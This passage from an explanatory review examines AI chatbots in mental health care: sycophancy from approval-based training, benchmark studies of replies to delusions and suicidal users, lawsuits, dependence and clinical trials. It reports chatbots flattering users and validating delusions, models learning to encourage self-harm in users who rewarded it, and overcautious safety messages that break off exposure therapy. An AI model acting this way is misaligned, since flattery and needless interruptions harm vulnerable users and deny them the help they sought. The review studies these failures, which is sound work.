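A correction may also stop working when the model changes. In McCalla's study, two versions of Claude diagnosed anorexia in 45.6% and 12.9% of the same ambiguous cases, so replacing one version with another can greatly change how often a chatbot makes a diagnosis. Flathers and colleagues cite evidence that a model's recommendations for depression can change without announcement. Developers therefore need to repeat the tests after every update. The company behind a purpose-built therapy chatbot can do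 this for its own instructions and users, but a general-purpose chatbot may have no instructions from a clinician to test.

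## Excessive agreement, crises and dependence

A chatbot that treated every group alike could still harm users through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter them even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. Sycophancy comes largely from training on people's ratings, which can also pass on the raters' biases.

### How training on approval produces agreement

If the man who has felt low since he changed jobs types "They all think I'm stupid", a chatbot could sympathise with him for having such unkind colleagues, or ask what they have said or done to make him think so. The question is better CBT because it gets him to weigh the evidence. But a rater choosing between the two replies may prefer the sympathy because it is nicer to read, and won't know how he feels a month later.

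If raters prefer the sympathetic reply 60% of the time, the odds in its favour are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The reward model learns to score that reply higher. Further training then pushes the LLM towards high scores, while a penalty stops it from drifting too far from its original behaviour. In the standard version of this method, the ideal result is:

new odds = old odds × 1.5^(1/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. If the LLM wrote the two replies equally often before this training, the old odds are 1. With β at 0.1, the new odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so the LLM writes the sympathetic reply about 98% of the time. Real training doesn't reach this result exactly, and developers reward other qualities too, but the example shows how a mild preference among raters can lead the model to write the preferred reply almost every time.

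Users' approval can be an even worse guide. Moore and colleagues, in the 2025 study that also measured stigma, cite experiments that trained models to give users what they wanted, including some users who rewarded encouragement to self-harm. The models could learn to recognise these users and encourage them to harm themselves.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after users complained that it validated them too much. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company later acknowledged it had not treated the problem as a reason to delay the launch. The paper also cites research finding that training models to be warm and empathetic makes them more sycophantic, especially when users reveal that they are vulnerable. Developers who aim for the warmth that readers rate highly may therefore produce models that agree with users more than intended.

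Therapists can't simply agree with their patients, because part of the job is helping them question beliefs that keep them ill. Moore and colleagues cite the American Psychological Association's description of therapy as a combination of support and confrontation. Confrontation can be gentle, as in the example OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives of a desired reply to a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The reply acknowledges his fear, tells him plainly that no aircraft can do this, and suggests people he could talk to.

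### When reassurance is the problem

Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) is harder for a chatbot to handle than delusions. An accurate chatbot has grounds to dispute a delusion because it is false, but it can make OCD worse by giving correct answers. People with OCD have distressing, unwanted thoughts and feel driven to relieve the distress, often by asking for reassurance.

Suppose a woman called Maya drives over a pothole on her way home and can't shake the thought that she has hit a cyclist. She describes the bump to a chatbot and asks whether she would have noticed a collision. It replies that she would almost certainly have heard and felt one. Her anxiety drops, but 20 minutes later she remembers that the radio was on and asks whether it could have drowned out the noise. The chatbot reassures her again. By midnight she has also asked about the mirrors, the rain and the local news.

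None of these answers is wrong, but Maya learns from each one that she has to ask to make the fear bearable. She never finds out that the fear would have faded anyway, so she goes back to the chatbot sooner when the next doubt comes. In exposure and response prevention, the usual psychological treatment, her therapist would instead have her drive the same road and then resist going back to check, searching the news or asking anyone. If Maya said, "But I'd have noticed, wouldn't I?", the therapist would remind her of their agreement and leave the question unanswered. A rater who saw only that exchange would probably think the therapist was unkind.

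Maya's husband might reassure her too, but he would eventually get tired or notice that this was her tenth question. A chatbot is available all night, and each of its replies would pass a test that examined it alone.

A purpose-built chatbot could avoid this if its stored notes included Maya's diagnosis and the agreement not to answer. A general-purpose chatbot may not know that she has OCD, and most people who ask such a question once deserve a straight answer. The danger is plausible but still largely theoretical. Vecchione and colleagues cite a paper arguing that general-purpose chatbots may reinforce the reassurance-seeking and avoidance found in anxiety and OCD, but they report no measurements of this effect.

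### Replies to delusions, suicidal thoughts and other symptoms

Moore and colleagues tested how LLMs reply to people with serious symptoms. They wrote two messages each for delusions, hallucinations, mania, suicidal thoughts, and obsessions and compulsions. Each message had a yes-or-no question for judging whether a reply was appropriate. For example, when the user was convinced they were dead, a reply passed only if it told them they were probably alive. GPT-4o marked the replies, and two team members classified 100 by hand to check its marking.

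Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time. GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 models did so less than 80% of the time, even after instructions drawn from clinical guidelines had greatly improved their replies. The models responded appropriately to mania almost every time and to suicidal thoughts about 80% of the time, but GPT-4o and the largest Llama model did so for delusions only about 45% of the time. Five commercial chatbots that people use for therapy passed about half the tests. Noni, which belongs to a therapy platform, did worst, passing around 40%.

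In the suicide tests, a user mentioned a serious setback and then asked a factual question whose answer could be dangerous. Some models expressed sympathy, or even recommended professional help, but then answered the question as if it were unrelated to the user's distress.

The test for delusions may have been too strict. All the LLMs invited the user who felt dead to say more, and a therapist might start the same way, since flat contradiction rarely persuades someone with a delusion. Noni's reply is harder to defend, because it sympathised with the user's feelings "after passing away". There were also only ten messages, so each commercial chatbot's score rests on ten replies.

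Newer models recognise most emergencies if someone gives them the facts. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) wrote 112 psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency, from routine care to immediate assessment, and asked 15 chatbots, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, how soon each person needed help. The chatbots underestimated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), always by recommending help within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. In these cases, they often noted that the person was deteriorating badly but argued that there was no active suicidal intent or current violence.

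The chatbots made 786 errors, and 763 of them overstated the urgency. The other 23 were the missed emergencies, so the chatbots never underestimated the urgency of any other case. They were right about only 19.6% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week, mostly because they recommended help sooner. Clinicians also found the task difficult, and two of them chose the same urgency level for a case only 63% of the time.

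The 5.5% is probably lower than it would be in real conversations, because each message contained every relevant fact and was typically more than 500 words long. Kira's two short sentences about lying awake would have given the chatbots far less information.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on real conversations. Eighteen people who said that chatbots had fed their delusions or otherwise harmed them gave the researchers their chat logs. The researchers selected 589 stretches of conversation that showed harmful patterns and had each model write the next reply at every turn. Another LLM then checked the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or professing romantic feelings.

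| Who wrote the replies | Sycophantic | Delusional | Relational, such as romantic | Helped with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original chatbots (mostly GPT-4o) | 62.2% | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 35.5% | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 21% | 15.6% | 11.1% | under 1% |

The first row is high partly because the team chose conversations in which the chatbot had behaved badly. The second and third rows are a fairer comparison and still show a large improvement. GPT-5.4 also discouraged users from harming themselves or others in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 25% in the original conversations.

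Other recent models did much worse. A version of Grok 4.20 showed relational behaviour in 53.4% of replies and helped with harm in 11.6%. Larger or newer models were not consistently better than others from the same company. Claude Opus 4.7 showed relational behaviour in 27% of replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Longer conversations made several of these behaviours more common. In one comparison, adding 350 earlier messages raised the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm from 30% to 41.1%. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that its models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations, but it used its own tests and definition of a good reply. *DelusionEval* suggests that a short test can make a chatbot look safer than it is for someone who has been talking to it for weeks.

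All the conversations came from 18 people, so these percentages don't show how often ordinary users get such replies. The newer models also had to continue from an older chatbot's replies, and the conversations might never have gone that far if the newer models had been used from the start. The LLM that judged the replies agreed with human raters about 78% of the time. No therapists answered the same messages, so the study can't show how far the best models still fall short of therapists.

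A purpose-built chatbot may be safer than a general-purpose one. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports benchmark tests of Ash, the chatbot its maker withdrew from the UK. On self-harm and suicide, 0.4% of Ash's replies were harmful, compared with 12% for GPT-5, 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2. On eating disorders, 8.4% of Ash's replies were harmful. Ash also gave fewer direct answers to questions about suicide, which is safer when an answer could help someone die but less helpful to a worried parent.

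### Safety habits that interrupt treatment

A chatbot can also fail patients by being too careful. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, patients relive the traumatic memory in detail, usually describing it in the present tense. The therapist keeps their attention on the memory so that they learn the distress is bearable and will pass. Comforting them when the distress is greatest teaches them to escape the memory, much as answering Maya's questions teaches her to escape doubt.

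In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 250 moments from artificial sessions of this therapy. In one, a client reliving a car crash describes facing the oncoming traffic, unable to move. The reference answer is only a request to rate the distress, which keeps the client in the memory. Qwen 3.5 instead told the client they were safe in the room and suggested a slow breath. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did much the same and added a crisis line.

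Three of the four models wrote "you are safe" in more than a third of their replies. In 49 cases, Gemini treated a client's memory as a present emergency. For example, it told a client recalling a hostage situation to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene. The judges also flagged 274 replies for recommending crisis lines or emergency services during the exercise. Gemini wrote 139 of these, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote only two.

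Suhas and colleagues blame safety training, but they didn't compare the same model with and without it. Three LLMs judged the replies, and they disagreed considerably. GPT-5.4 gave the replies an average of 0.90 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave them 0.52, apparently because Claude gave more weight to the rules of exposure therapy. The finding that most models' performance collapsed in the most dangerous situations comes from only six scenarios. The paper gives Sonnet's appropriateness score in those scenarios as 0.72 in one place and 0.33 in another.

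A second experiment seems to count good practice as a failure. The team took 29 CBT exercises on everyday problems such as housework and added a statement that the client was having thoughts of self-harm. Sonnet usually completed the exercise, but in 31% of cases the judges flagged it for adding a safety message, often a closing question about how the client was. Qwen and Gemini never did this, and the paper calls them robust. But a therapist whose patient mentioned self-harm would be expected to stop the exercise and ask about the self-harm.

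The exposure examples are more convincing, because the patient was describing the past and the therapy required them to continue. Even so, a general-purpose chatbot often can't tell whether a message describes a memory or something happening now, and no therapist is present if the exercise goes wrong. Its caution may be sensible for most users but make it unsuitable for exposure therapy. A purpose-built chatbot could have instructions for the treatment, and a clinician could decide which patients are ready for it.

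### Users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first two percentages into about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, based on more than 800 million weekly users.

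These figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal or psychotic. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are ill, and some of them presumably turned to ChatGPT because they were already in distress. The figures also depend on automatic detection, which is difficult when a problem is this rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of users with suicidal plans and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, 150 of whom have such plans, it would flag:

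correctly: 0.90 × 150 = 135

wrongly: 0.01 × 99,850 = about 999

Only about 12% of the people the detector flagged would have suicidal plans. If the chatbot showed a crisis line to everyone flagged, most would find it unnecessary. A stricter detector would bother fewer people but miss more of the 150 who have such plans. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and says its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

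OpenAI also reported that clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o when they compared responses to difficult messages about suicide and self-harm. Across the subjects they reviewed, the clinicians agreed with each other about the quality of 71% to 77% of replies.

### Lawsuits over deaths

In February 2024, the American teenager Sewell Setzer III killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued the company, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her case and several others. The settlement did not establish whether the chatbot caused his death.

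In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT guided him towards suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. Other plaintiffs have since accused GPT-4o of intensifying users' delusions and suicidal thoughts. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes a Canadian mother's lawsuit in California over her daughter's death.

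In October 2026, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new lawsuits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In the same week, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against the company. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note that many of the states' claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media.

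*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, August 2026) describes such lawsuits as allegations on which no court has ruled. The October cases are newer still. Chat logs can show what a chatbot wrote, which is sometimes damning enough to justify changing the product, but they can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot. Lawsuits also can't show how common such deaths are, because people whom a chatbot helped through a crisis have no reason to sue.

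### Dependence

Most users who come to rely on a chatbot never have a crisis that would trigger a safety filter. Vecchione and colleagues interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and eight of them also kept diaries for four weeks. Most had started with practical tasks such as work assignments and moved on to personal matters without noticing. One said she only realised this had happened when she asked herself, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" Several worried about depending on the chatbot or hearing only their own side of an argument, but kept using it because other support was harder to get.

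These accounts can't show whether chatbots make people dependent or attract people who have little other support. To investigate this, researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text or with one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. According to Diel and colleagues, these assignments had no significant effects, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse psychosocial outcomes and were more dependent on it.

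Ophir and colleagues have replied that the trial does not show harm. Its design supports them, because the researchers randomised the kind of conversation but let participants decide how much to talk beyond the daily minimum. As with the users of Limbic's app, those who used the chatbot most may have differed from the others at the start, for example by being lonelier.

A study of 3,843 adolescents that Diel and colleagues review also suggests that distress comes before dependence. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. But neither study shows that heavy use is safe. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, and four weeks may be too short for someone to lose touch with friends. A better experiment would ask randomly chosen heavy users to cut down, then compare their loneliness with that of the other heavy users.

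Researchers also disagree about what counts as dependence. In one survey of 1,000 users, 76% had light to moderate dependence, according to a questionnaire the researchers had designed themselves. Other teams have adapted questionnaires on smartphone or internet addiction, and nobody has properly checked the results against clinical assessments. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may score highly on such a scale yet be less miserable than before.

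Users who are attached to a chatbot can still be hurt when the company changes it or shuts it down. For another study in the review, researchers interviewed 58 users of the companion app Soulmate after it shut down. They described the loss as similar to a death, and some tried to recreate their companion on another chatbot. A patient can grieve for a therapist too, but therapists normally prepare patients for the end of treatment.

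### The evidence on harm as a whole

Diel and colleagues searched for every paper on how LLM chatbots might harm mental health, and included 119. They found 22 kinds of harm in the 32 papers that discuss the risks in general terms without new data. Thirteen of those papers mention privacy, 12 false information, 12 bias and nine sycophancy. These counts show which harms experts worry about, but not how often those harms occur.

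The other 87 papers cover narrower subjects:

| Subject | Papers | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use for mental health support | 29 | 18 tests of replies to invented messages |
| Dependence | 36 | 19 surveys that correlate use with other problems |
| Relying on chatbots for thinking | 15 | A mixture, including three experiments |
| Delusions and psychosis | 7 | Six theoretical papers |

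The strongest evidence concerns users' thinking. In experiments, people did worse on tasks after handing similar work to a chatbot, which matters more to students than to most patients. Diel and colleagues found almost no evidence on whether sycophancy or bad replies in a crisis make users' symptoms worse. A user might follow a harmful reply, argue with it or ignore it, and tests with invented messages can't show which happens.

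The review deliberately excluded research on benefits, so it can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good. The reviewers also agreed only moderately on which papers to include (0.44 out of 1). They recommend studying the chat histories of people who developed delusions, which *DelusionEval* began to do with its 18 volunteers. To estimate how often chatbots cause harm, researchers would also need conversations from users who weren't harmed, and some measure of how both groups fared afterwards.

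## Whether symptoms improve: the clinical trials

Only randomised trials that follow users for weeks can show whether people get better with a chatbot. Sohn, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots*, found 39 such trials of depression or anxiety published by October 2025. In 31, the chatbot chose from prewritten replies. The other eight tested chatbots that generate their own replies, and four of them were published in 2025. Most of the trial evidence therefore concerns an older kind of chatbot than people now use.

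The best-known older trial is Woebot's first, from 2017. Seventy American students with symptoms of depression or anxiety spent two weeks with either Woebot or an e-book. The Woebot group ended up less depressed than the e-book group (effect size about 0.44), but Im and Woo note that the groups did not differ significantly in anxiety. Final scores were available for 31 of the 34 students given Woebot and 25 of the 36 given the e-book, so the outcomes of 11 e-book readers are unknown. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* reports that a later trial found four weeks of Woebot non-inferior to a clinician-led CBT group, but the review gives no effect size.

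### Therabot against a waiting list

A 2025 trial tested Therabot, the Dartmouth chatbot trained on simulated therapy dialogues. It recruited 210 American adults with marked symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half got Therabot and the rest went on a waiting list. The main treatment lasted four weeks, and users could carry on for another four.

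| Average fall in score | Therabot, 4 weeks | Waiting list, 4 weeks | Therabot, 8 weeks | Waiting list, 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 6.1 | 2.6 | 7.9 | 4.2 |
| Generalised anxiety | 2.3 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Eating disorder symptoms | 9.8 | 1.7 | 10.2 | 3.7 |

The three questionnaires use different scales, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The published effect sizes are 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating disorder symptoms. These would be large effects for any psychological treatment, but they come from a statistical model. A plainer calculation for depression at four weeks divides the gap between the groups by the standard deviation of people's changes, which was about 6.1:

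(6.1 − 2.6) ÷ 6.1 = 0.57

That is still a good result, but by the eighth week people on the waiting list, who received no treatment, had improved more than half as much as Therabot's users.

Users spent more than six hours with Therabot on average. They rated their alliance with it about as highly as patients in other studies rate their therapists, though volunteers for a chatbot trial differ from patients in clinics.

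The researchers also monitored the conversations. Sohn and colleagues report that, among roughly 105 users, staff stepped in 15 times because of a safety concern such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something Therabot should not have written, such as medical advice. The trial therefore tested Therabot with trained people monitoring it, and can't show how those 15 conversations would have gone without them.

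National Elf Service lists the researchers' explanations for the result, including that Therabot is based on proven therapies and that users could talk to it at any hour. Both are plausible, but a trial with a waiting-list control can't test either one or separate them from the effects of attention and expectation.

### Kai against group therapy

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, 2026), published in *JAMA Network Open*, reports a trial led by Anat Shoshani at Reichman University in Israel. For 12 weeks, 995 Israeli university students in psychological distress used a chatbot called Kai, attended face-to-face group therapy, or stayed on a waiting list. Kai combines CBT with several related therapies, asks about the user's mood every day, and offers both set exercises and open conversation. Software checks for signs of acute distress, and licensed clinicians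 review what it flags.

The Kai group did 2.17 points better on anxiety than the therapy group (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 2.67) and 2.15 points better than the waiting list (1.65 to 2.65), according to ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*. Kai's users also gained more in well-being than the therapy group. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reported that students responded better to the AI than to in-person group therapy.

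In July 2026, the team published a second paper, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), about 977 students with the same three options over 12 weeks. The two papers' results are so close that they may describe largely the same students, and counting them as separate confirmations would be unwise. The second paper is useful because it gives the average scores.

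| | Start | 12 weeks | 3 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7): Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 6.18 |
| Anxiety: group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.53 |
| Anxiety: waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | 8.78 |
| Depression (PHQ-9): Kai | 7.64 | 6.72 | 6.52 |
| Depression: group therapy | 8.15 | 7.88 | 8.04 |
| Depression: waiting list | 7.91 | 8.90 | 8.75 |

Students in group therapy became more anxious, by almost exactly as much as students who got no treatment. Outside stress may have affected all three groups. The Washington Times (2026) dates the *JAMA* trial from 1 April to 27 October 2025, a period that included university exams and Israel's war with Iran in June. But shared stress doesn't explain why group therapy gave no protection against it.

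Shoshani and colleagues expected Kai to do better because students can open it as soon as they feel distressed, whereas a therapy group meets at a fixed time. That might have mattered a great deal in a frightening summer. But the results would also fit if the group therapy suited these students badly. It was a general programme, not one designed for anxiety, and some anxious people find it hard to talk about themselves in front of strangers.

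The trial can't show that Kai relieves anxiety better than effective group therapy, because the group therapy in this trial had no detectable effect on anxiety. Kai's 2.17-point advantage over it therefore amounts to a second advantage over the waiting list. Without the waiting list as a comparison, the group therapy's lack of effect would have gone unnoticed, and Kai would have appeared simply to outperform human therapists.

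More than half of Kai's advantage on anxiety also came from the other students getting worse:

Kai: 7.22 − 6.31 = 0.91 points better

waiting list: 8.66 − 7.50 = 1.16 points worse

total gap: 0.91 + 1.16 = 2.07 points

If Kai prevented a rise in anxiety, that is a real benefit, but a student whose score improved by 0.91 points on a 21-point scale may not have noticed the change.

The comparison is fairer for depression, because group therapy improved it by 1.25 points more than the waiting list did (0.61 to 1.90). Kai improved it by 1.91 points more than the waiting list (1.26 to 2.55). Kai's advantage over group therapy was 0.65 points (0.01 to 1.30), which did not meet the stricter significance threshold the team had set because it was testing five outcomes. A 99% interval, which matches that threshold, would run from about 1.5 points in Kai's favour to 0.2 points against it. Kai was therefore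 probably no worse than this group therapy for students with mild depression. This finding is more modest than the one about anxiety, but more believable.

Symptoms of post-traumatic stress fell slightly in all three groups, with no difference between them. The students started with an average score of 4.40 on a short questionnaire on which young adults average about 4.0, so there was little to treat. The result therefore provides almost no evidence about people who have the disorder.

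Three months after the treatment ended, Kai's users still scored 2.01 points lower on anxiety than the waiting-list group (1.23 to 2.78) and 1.79 points lower on depression (0.75 to 2.83). Group therapy's advantage on depression had shrunk to 0.93 points and was no longer significant. Only 629 of the 977 students (64%) answered at this stage. The paper's table gives 12-week averages for all 977. If all of them filled in the questionnaires, that response rate would be remarkable for a chatbot trial.

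The paper also reports that 56.5% of Kai users with clinical-level anxiety at the start no longer had it after 12 weeks. The cut-off is a score of 10, so a drop from 10 to 9 counts as recovery, as does a drop from 18 to 3. The students' depression symptoms were also mild on average at the start, with a mean PHQ-9 score of 7.9, and the team excluded anyone who had a severe psychiatric disorder or was already in therapy.

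Lonely students used Kai about twice as much as the least lonely and improved more. Shoshani and colleagues think the extra use explains the extra improvement. But students chose how much to use Kai, so this explanation has the same weakness as Limbic's comparison of its users.

### A therapy chatbot against ChatGPT

In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) tested whether a purpose-built chatbot helps people more than ChatGPT does. They studied 147 English-speaking adults in three groups. One group used ChatMind, an app based on solution-focused therapy, which spends little time on the causes of a problem and helps people find a small step towards solving it. Another used ChatGPT, which then ran mostly on GPT-4o, and the third only filled in questionnaires. Both chatbot groups were supposed to have nine conversations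 in three weeks.

| Compared with no treatment | ChatMind | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 2.67 points better | 2.47 points better |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 1.98 points better (not significant) | 1.41 points better (not significant) |
| Completed all nine sessions | 39% | 62% |

The two chatbots differed by 0.19 points on the PHQ-9, but the interval ran from 2.59 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.20 points in ChatGPT's, which is too wide to conclude that the therapeutic design added nothing. Either chatbot could be better than the other by almost as much as both seemed to beat no treatment. Kuta and colleagues describe the trial as a pilot, and they calculated its sample size assuming a very large effect.

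Even the evidence for a benefit over no treatment is weak. The researchers used a one-sided test, which tests only for improvement and halves the p-value. After correction for the eight planned comparisons, ChatMind's p-value was 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. A two-sided test would have given about 0.09. Neither chatbot showed a significant benefit on a second questionnaire, which measures how much depression interferes with daily life. Both improvements on the PHQ-9 were also smaller than 3.3 points, which researchers commonly take as the smallest change that matters to a patient.

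Many participants also dropped out. The paper reports that 92 of the 147 completed the final survey, but its table of participants implies that only 71 remained. For ChatMind, the two figures are 28 and 15 out of 44, a serious discrepancy in a group that size. People may have stopped using ChatMind because it required a promotional code or because its sessions followed a set plan.

The researchers asked the ChatGPT group to talk to it three times a week, for at least ten minutes, about whatever was bothering them, as if it were a therapy chatbot. This isn't how people ordinarily use ChatGPT, and setting aside time to put troubles into words may help regardless of who or what replies. None of the participants was in psychiatric treatment, and most had a favourable view of AI. The trial provides no evidence that ChatGPT is a safe substitute for therapy for someone who is seriously ill.

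### What an effect of 0.31 amounts to

One trial can go wrong in many ways, so reviewers pool them in a meta-analysis, which takes a weighted average of the effects. Sohn and colleagues pooled 38 trials with 7,401 participants and found an effect of 0.31 on depression, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.46. To turn that into points on the PHQ-9, multiply it by the standard deviation, which was 5.16 among Shoshani's students at the start:

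0.31 × 5.16 = 1.6 points

The interval for the average gain runs from 0.9 to 2.4 points. Individual gains may differ from the 1.6-point average. For example, the average would be the same if a third of users improved by nearly five points more than they would have anyway and the others gained nothing.

The effect size also gives the chance that a randomly chosen chatbot user ends up less depressed than a randomly chosen person in the control group. If scores follow a bell curve, this is

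Φ(0.31 ÷ √2) = Φ(0.22) = 59%

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the chatbot did nothing, the chance would be 50%. So in 100 such pairs, the chatbot user would come out ahead in 59 and the untreated person in 41.

This small benefit may be worth having from something that costs little and needs no appointment, but it would be a poor reason to give up a therapist. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of earlier reviews, lists an 18-trial meta-analysis that found an effect of 0.26 on depression, described there as similar to that of face-to-face therapy. Such a comparison is between separate groups of trials, with different patients and controls.

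### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Several other teams have pooled the trials since late 2025. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) covers only trials of CBT chatbots in adults with at least mild symptoms. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also covers CBT chatbots but includes fewer trials. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers only depression measured by the PHQ-9. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers only generative chatbots.

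| Review | Trials | Effect on depression | Effect on anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sohn and colleagues | 39 | 0.31 (0.17 to 0.46) | 0.28 (0.05 to 0.51) |
| Gong and colleagues | 29 | 0.55 (0.40 to 0.70) | 0.26 (0.14 to 0.37) |
| Yuan and colleagues | 10 | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |
| Huang and colleagues | 11 | 0.46 (−0.10 to 1.02) | Not examined |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 | 0.49 (0.03 to 0.96) | 0.43 (−0.18 to 1.03) |

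Positive numbers favour the chatbot. All the estimates show some average benefit for depression, although Huang's interval includes zero. For anxiety, the estimates range from no effect to a moderate one.

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in who took part in the trials. Sohn and colleagues found an effect on depression of 0.64 in clinical samples, 0.34 in people with milder symptoms and only 0.07 in people recruited without regard to symptoms. They suggest this might partly reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to drift back towards average. But that should happen equally in the control group, so it can't easily create a difference between the two groups. A simpler explanation is that people who aren't depressed have little room to improve.

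The figure of 0.64 also needs care, because only two of the ten "clinical" trials recruited people for depression. One was the Therabot trial and the other had 17 teenagers. The ten trials also include people with insomnia, diabetes, irritable bowel syndrome, Parkinson's disease and chronic pain.

The reviewers also calculated their effects in different units, and this may matter more than anything else in the table. Sohn and colleagues compared the groups' final scores and divided by the standard deviation of those scores. Gong and colleagues compared how much each group had changed, and divided by the standard deviation of the changes. People's changes usually vary less than their scores do, because someone who starts out very depressed tends to stay more depressed than average. If r is the correlation between a person's first and last scores, and scores are equally spread out at both times,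 then:

standard deviation of changes = standard deviation of scores × √(2 × (1 − r))

Where a trial did not report what they needed, Gong and colleagues assumed that r was 0.85 for depression. Suppose a chatbot lowers PHQ-9 scores by 1.8 points more than the control condition does, and scores have a standard deviation of 6. The standard deviation of the changes is then 6 × √0.30 = 3.3, and the two methods give:

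1.8 ÷ 6 = 0.30

1.8 ÷ 3.3 = 0.55

These are almost exactly Sohn's and Gong's results for depression. The match is partly luck, since the reviews include different trials and not all of Gong's trials needed the assumption. Still, 0.55 and 0.31 could describe the same improvement in patients. For anxiety, Gong and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.67, which inflates the figure much less, and the two reviews nearly agree.

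Huang's interval is wide for a different reason. The review lists an effect of 3.30 for Woebot's first trial, while other reviews give 0.44. An effect that large would mean that a Woebot user did better than an e-book reader 99 times out of 100 after two weeks with a scripted chatbot, which no psychological treatment achieves. The most likely explanation is that the review confused the standard deviation with the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an average and is much smaller. With about 28 people in each group, that mistake would make an effect look five times too large. Huang and colleagues did notice that the trial was an outlier, and removing it reduced a standard measure of disagreement between trials from 87% to 60%.

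Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, pooled trials that hardly belong together. Their anxiety trials include patients who used ChatGPT to learn about their anaesthetic before an operation, and Chinese students nervous about speaking English. Answering patients' questions about an operation may calm them a good deal, but it doesn't treat an anxiety disorder. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) complain more generally, in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, that earlier reviews have often lumped together different age groups, outcomes and control conditions.

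### The trouble with anxiety

Yuan's finding of no effect on anxiety rests on eight trials with 1,161 people, 639 of whom came from two trials. One tested a chatbot with health workers in Malawi, and the other tested Woebot with women who had recently had a baby. Gong and colleagues object to including either trial because participants did not need to have symptoms to join. More than half of the people in Yuan's anxiety analysis may therefore have had little anxiety to begin with.

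Yuan and colleagues list the Malawian health workers in one trial as having mild symptoms and the new mothers in the other as clinically diagnosed, but Sohn and colleagues put both groups in the non-clinical category. The new mothers dominate Yuan's comparison of chatbots with usual care, where the effect on depression was 0.09, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.39. This result is disappointing for anyone hoping to offer a chatbot to every woman after a birth, but it doesn't settle whether one would help those who develop postnatal depression.

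Yuan and colleagues' own explanation is that chatbots mostly leave out exposure (facing what one fears), the part of CBT that works best on anxiety. Only one of the ten trials used it. In the others, the chatbots mainly taught people to question their thoughts or plan activities, which suits depression better. Exposure also requires someone to judge how frightened the patient is and choose a step that is hard but bearable. Yuan and colleagues doubt that a chatbot can do this safely from typed messages.

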